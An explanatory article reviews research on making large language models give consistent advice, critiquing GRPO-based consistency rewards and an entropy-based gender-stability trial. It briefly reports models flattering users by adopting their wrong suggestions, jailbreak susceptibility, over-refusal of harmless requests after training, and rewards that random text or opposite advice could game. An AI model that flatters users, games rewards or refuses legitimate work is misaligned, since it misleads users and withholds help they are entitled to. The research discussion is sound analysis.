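One of the questions was a logic puzzle in which Keira has brothers and is the oldest in her family, Clarissa has brothers and is the youngest, and the model must say who has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues print begin by naming Keira. A majority vote would return "Keira" with an 80% share and conceal that some of the answers contradict themselves within a few lines. Someone reading all ten would see those contradictions and might work out the correct answer. Noticing contradictions can also affect users' trust. One ChatGPT user interviewed for *Fostering Appropriate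 Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) said that its inconsistent answers to simple questions had reduced their trust in it.

A larger experiment, reported in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), measured how 348 people used AI advice. Participants predicted, from short profiles, someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want a second meeting. They then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers and made a final decision. Three advisers led to better decisions than one, but five brought no further gain. When the advisers all or nearly all agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform, and wide disagreement confused people.

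These advisers were simple decision trees, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. Because they were separate models, their agreement was some independent evidence that an answer was right. Ten runs of one model share the same training and often make the same mistake, as they did in the twelve triage scenarios that GPT-5.2 got wrong every time. A doctor who sees that "10 out of 10" runs agreed could easily treat this as if ten colleagues had agreed.

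## Trials of training a model to be consistent

Voting, filtering and fixed formats leave the model unchanged, so a doctor who rewords her question may still get a different recommendation. A company that trains its own model, or adapts an open one, can use consistency training, which changes the model's parameters so that equivalent prompts lead to the same answer.

The basic method is to write several versions of a question, collect the model's answers, and measure how much they differ. Training software then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this over many questions. The choice of what to compare matters because a model can learn to give answers that look alike but contain different advice.

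### Paraphrases and penalties

The simplest method is fine-tuning, which here means training an existing model further on several wordings of each question, all paired with the same answer. In *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on answers from GPT-4, the most consistent of the models they compared. Training a model to copy fixed answers also penalizes harmless variations, such as "Nov. 16" for "November 16th".

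A second method penalizes a model for giving the same answer different probabilities under different wordings. If the model gives "restart" a probability of 70% under one wording and 50% under another, the penalty pulls the two toward each other. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trace this idea to a 2022 method that pulled the probabilities for each wording toward the average across all wordings. In later tests, this method made answers more consistent but worse overall, probably because the average included wordings the model handled badly.

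Hejabi and colleagues instead train the model to give the same answer to every wording of a question, using the answer that more than half of the wordings lead to. They skip questions that have no such answer. A second training term moves the model's differing or uncertain answers toward its confident majority answers. Over 11 sets of classification questions, agreement between wordings rose by 11.6% on average, and F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, rose by 8.9%. The 2022 method lowered agreement by 0.4% and raised F1 by only 1.4%.

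This method needs no correct answers, but it has the same weakness as voting. When most wordings of a question lead the model to the same wrong answer, training teaches it to give that answer to the other wordings too.

Consistency training can also teach a model to ignore a user's opinion. Models tend to agree with a user who says "I like answer A, but what do you think?" This tendency is called sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded each model's answer to the plain question, then trained it to give the same answer when the prompt included the user's opinion. Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller open models became less likely to accept wrong suggestions, and their scores on a general-knowledge exam did not fall.

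Training on recorded answers can damage a model's other abilities, however. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which the model writes its own answer to a prompt that includes the user's opinion. A frozen copy of the model, which sees only the plain question, then scores that answer token by token, and training moves the model toward the copy's probabilities. Across three models, this method reduced the share of answers that adopted the user's wrong suggestion from 15.4% to 8.1%, while training on recorded answers reduced it to 11.2%. In one case, training on recorded answers also lowered a mathematics test score by 28 points. The new method largely avoided such losses.

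### Rewarding answers that agree

Reinforcement learning gives each answer a score, called a reward, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. It suits advice because nobody has to write an ideal answer. Most of the recent work on consistency uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath project introduced in 2024 to improve mathematical reasoning.

GRPO samples a group of answers, scores them, and compares each score with the others:

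*A* = (*R* − mean of *R*) / standard deviation of *R*

Here *R* is an answer's reward and *A* is its advantage. If three answers earn rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, their advantages are −1, 0 and +1. The software then makes the tokens of the third answer more likely and those of the first less likely.

Two parts of the training objective keep the model from changing too quickly. For each token, the software divides the new probability by the old one to get ρ. It then maximizes the smaller of ρ*A* and the same product with ρ limited to a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. It also subtracts a penalty, the KL term, that grows as the model moves away from a reference version of itself.

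Hamman, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*, used GRPO to train models that answer questions from Wikipedia passages. They wrote six wordings of each question and sampled four answers to each wording. Each answer's reward was its average similarity to the answers to the other wordings, measured by shared words. For questions with short answers, they added a reward for correctness. After training, another model judged whether the answers to five wordings conveyed the same information.

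| Questions | Consistent answers, before | Consistent answers, after | Correct, before | Correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 77.8% | 91.3% | 56% | 77% |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 62.5% | 73.6% | 37% | 45% |
| 2Wiki (combining facts) | 65.5% | 77.8% | 28% | 39% |
| MuSiQue (combining facts) | 48.2% | 72.3% | 8% | 23% |
| ELI5 (long explanations) | 62.8% | 72.7% | 74% | 78% |
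| Natural Questions (long answers) | 53.2% | 59.3% | 61% | 59% |

*Llama 3.1 8B. For the last two sets, a model judged correctness, and training used no correct answers.*

The accuracy gains in the first four rows come partly from the reward for correct answers. In a separate trivia test, the smaller Qwen 2.5 3B answered 42% of the questions correctly before training, 51.5% after training for consistency alone, 54% after training for accuracy alone, and 60% after training for both. Rewarding agreement can therefore improve accuracy by itself. Hamman and colleagues suggest this is because correct answers tend to recur across different wordings and passages, while invented ones vary.

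The test sets in the last two rows are closest to advice, because many different answers can be good. Consistency rose by 6 to 10 points on these sets, and accuracy barely changed. The table's accuracy figures are all whole percentages, which suggests about 100 test questions per set, so changes of two to four points could easily be due to chance.

Hamman and colleagues turned sampling off for these tests, so the figures measure how consistently the model answers when a question is reworded, not when the same question is repeated. With sampling on at a temperature of 0.5, the figure in the last row fell from 59.3% to 58.1%.

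### A trial on job and investment questions

Prabhune and colleagues trained a model on questions they had assembled from posts on Reddit, Quora and the finance site MarketWatch for *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2025). In one, a 34-year-old parent with a baby asks how to buy a house, save and retire at 65. Every question has a male and a female version.

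The reward is *R* = α*H* + β*F*, where *H* is helpfulness, *F* is stability, and the weights α and β add up to 1. The list of training settings doesn't include α or β.

The helpfulness score is the entropy of the answer's text, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of the text that each symbol makes up. It is low when a text repeats a few symbols and high when it uses many symbols evenly. The earlier paper describes the symbols as words, but its published procedure counts characters. The reported scores of about 4 to 5 fit characters, whereas a few hundred words of English would score around 7 if each word counted as a symbol. The software rescales the entropy to run from 0 to 1 within each group.

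Stability depends on the entropy gap, the absolute difference between the entropies of the answers to the male and female versions. *F* is 1 minus the ratio of the average gap to the largest gap. For example, answers with entropies of 4.35 and 4.56 have a gap of 0.21. If the average gap is also 0.21 and the largest is 0.50, *F* is 0.58.

Prabhune and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a very small model with one billion parameters, for 250 steps. Each step used the two versions of a question and three answers to each version, for 1,500 answers in all. They then compared the original and trained models on questions held back from training.

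| Questions | Model | Average entropy, male version | Average entropy, female version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Original | 4.56 | 4.62 | 0.07 |
| Jobs | Trained | 4.56 | 4.56 | 0.84 |
| Investment | Original | 4.35 | 4.56 | 0.16 |
| Investment | Trained | 4.45 | 4.48 | 0.72 |

The gaps narrowed, and Prabhune and colleagues conclude that training made the recommendations more stable. However, neither gap met the usual standard of evidence before training (a p-value below 0.05), so there may have been no real difference to reduce.

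The larger p-values after training don't show that the male and female answers became equal. For the investment questions, the reported test implies that the gap after training could still be about 0.2, as large as the one measured before. The measured gap narrowed from 0.21 to 0.03, a change of only about one standard error. To show equality, the researchers would have had to decide in advance how small a gap is negligible and then rule out anything larger.

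The results for individual questions are weaker still. They cover 25 job questions and 26 investment questions, and the reported p-values are consistent with about 50 answers to each version. On the investment questions, the gap narrowed for 13 and widened for 13, and its average size fell from 0.036 to 0.030. Training had more effect on the job questions, where the average gap fell from 0.027 to 0.015, although it widened for 10 of the 25. The number of questions with a significant gap fell from two to none for jobs and rose from one to two for investment, but chance alone would produce about one in each set.

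These question-level averages also don't reproduce the original model's headline gaps. Averaged over the 26 investment questions, the female version's entropy was only 0.02 higher before training, compared with 0.21 in the headline result. On the job questions, the male version's entropy was slightly higher, the reverse of the headline result. The headline figures may be based on one answer per question, like the equivalent tests in the earlier paper, which would make them much more subject to chance.

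### Opposite advice with the same score

Even a large and certain fall in the entropy gap would be little evidence that the advice had become more consistent. "Buy bonds, sell stocks" and "Buy stocks, sell bonds" contain the same characters in a different order, so the entropy gap between them is zero. Under this reward, a model that gives the first answer to men and the second to women counts as perfectly stable. Swapping a salary of $95,000 for one of $59,000 also leaves the gap at zero.

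That example resembles a finding in the earlier paper, where the jobs Llama 3 suggested to men had higher median salaries than those it suggested to women.

The earlier paper also compared entropy with GPT-4o's judgments of which of two Llama 3 8B answers contained more information, the one to the male version or the one to the female version. GPT-4o chose the answer to the male version for 71% of the job questions and 77% of the investment questions, while entropy showed no significant difference (p = 0.60 and 0.76). The answer to the male version always came first, which may have influenced GPT-4o's choices. But its choices split almost evenly when it compared GPT-4 Turbo's answers in the same order, so order probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

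The helpfulness term has a similar flaw. A text that used all 95 characters on a standard keyboard equally often would have an entropy of 6.6, well above 4.8, the highest average for any question in the trial. Random typing would therefore score as more helpful than real advice. The KL term discourages the model from going that far, but the reward still favors text with more digits, symbols and capital letters.

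### Does the group comparison reduce variation?

Prabhune and colleagues argue that GRPO suits training for consistency because its grouped form "directly encodes variance minimization as part of the learning signal". This seems to be a mistake. Subtracting the group's average reward makes training less noisy by showing which answers scored better than usual, but it doesn't reward the answers for being alike. If the reward favored unusual answers, the same update would make the model's answers more varied.

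Comparing answers only with others to the same prompt can hide the gap that training is supposed to close. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that standard GRPO scales the rewards for each prompt separately. Suppose the answers to the male version of a prompt earn 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and those to the female version earn 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Both sets have advantages of −1, 0 and +1, so the advantages don't reflect the 0.6 difference in average reward.

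The stability term may have vanished from the trial by Prabhune and colleagues in a similar way. In their formula, *F* is one score for the whole group. If every answer in a group receives the same *F*, subtracting the average reward cancels it and leaves only the entropy term. Training would then push the model only toward more varied characters. Average entropy on the investment questions rose from 4.42 to 4.50, but the reward favors higher entropy with or without the stability term, so the rise doesn't show whether the term canceled. It is also unclear which answers the software compared, because the paper describes three answers per prompt in one place and four per group in another. Training a second model without the stability term would show whether the term had any effect.

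GRPO can still make a model more consistent as a side effect, because it concentrates probability on the answers that score best. Whether the added consistency helps depends on the reward.

### What a better reward would compare

A useful reward would compare the specific recommendations, such as the drug, dose and waiting time, or the percentage to hold in stocks. For free text, the software could check whether each answer entails the other, which catches reversals that are missed by comparing shared words or embeddings. Hamman and colleagues expect entailment to be a promising signal, but their reward counts shared words, so "restart the drug" and "do not restart the drug" score as similar.

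If the advice is a yes or no, the software can compare the probabilities directly. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes using 500 pairs of yes-or-no questions to train a model that answers questions about medical images. The training gives equal weight to consistency and accuracy. One of the paper's measures is the margin, log *p*(yes) − log *p*(no), for each wording. If one wording gives "yes" a probability of 95% and another gives it 55%, the answers match at temperature zero, but the margins differ widely.

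Demir and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning improved a model's answers overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups. Part of the problem was the reward model, which scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a white or male person. Their most refined method takes the answers to the male version of a prompt, changes words such as "he" to "she", and scores them under the female version alongside that version's own answers. It then does the reverse under the male version, so any remaining gap in scores reflects the answers and not the prompt. They report smaller differences between groups with no loss of overall quality.

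Responses of equal quality can still give different advice. A well-argued case for restarting apixaban and one for withholding it could earn the same score, so a model could recommend one to men and the other to women without penalty. A reward for advice would need to compare the recommendations as well as the quality of the responses.

### How sameness can make advice worse

Rewarding agreement also turns a slight preference into a fixed answer. Suppose a model recommends restarting apixaban in 60% of runs and holding it in 40%, whatever the wording. Under a reward like the one used by Hamman and colleagues, a "restart" answer matches 60% of the others and a "hold" answer only 40%. "Restart" therefore gets a higher reward and becomes more common, which increases its advantage. Unless something else in training offset this, the model would end up recommending "restart" every time, though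 nothing about the patient has changed. A penalty on differences in probabilities between wordings would leave the 60/40 split unchanged as long as every wording produced it.

Hamman and colleagues acknowledge that training can produce answers that are consistent but wrong, and argue that this is better than being inconsistent and wrong. That is doubtful for medical or financial advice. A patient who gets two different answers has more reason to ask a doctor than one who gets the same wrong answer twice.

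Training for agreement alone can also make answers bland. "It depends on your situation, so consult a professional" fits nearly every question, and a model that always gave this answer would be perfectly consistent. Hamman and colleagues use the KL term to guard against this when they have no correct answers to train on. They also advise developers to watch for shorter answers, or for shared wording rising while judged accuracy falls. When they trained on one set of long-answer questions and tested on the other, consistency still improved. Accuracy matched the untrained model's on one set and was four points lower on the other. These results suggest that the model had not simply learned a few safe phrases.

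Irpan and colleagues saw this kind of drawback when they trained models to resist jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request. On one test, the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused many more harmless requests that looked dangerous. They warn that a model might learn to ignore too much of a prompt, and that their evaluations weren't exhaustive.

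Training pairs that aren't equivalent would teach a model to ignore details that should change its recommendation. When Hamman and colleagues had a model paraphrase questions without showing it the correct answers, it turned a question about someone's nationality into one about ethnic background. On one set of questions, the share of correct answers fell from 37% to 27% with such paraphrases, but was 36% when the paraphrasing model saw the answers.

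Pairs of prompts that differ only in the person's sex also need care, because sex can be relevant to the answer. For example, one of the test questions used by Prabhune and colleagues comes from a 58-year-old woman planning her retirement, and her sex may be relevant. Their reward penalizes an entropy gap between the answers to the male and female versions of every question, whether or not sex matters. Demir and colleagues avoid this by labeling about 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether the demographic detail matters, using rules they developed with experts. They train their models to give the same answer to both prompts only when the detail doesn't matter, and report that the models still adapt when it does.

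Developers have to test separately whether a model changes its advice when the relevant facts change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of clinical questions, found that keeping an answer stable when only a patient's race or sex is added is a different ability from identifying which change in the clinical facts would alter the answer. A developer could therefore both test and train a model on pairs of cases that require different advice, and withhold the reward in training when the model makes the same recommendation for both.
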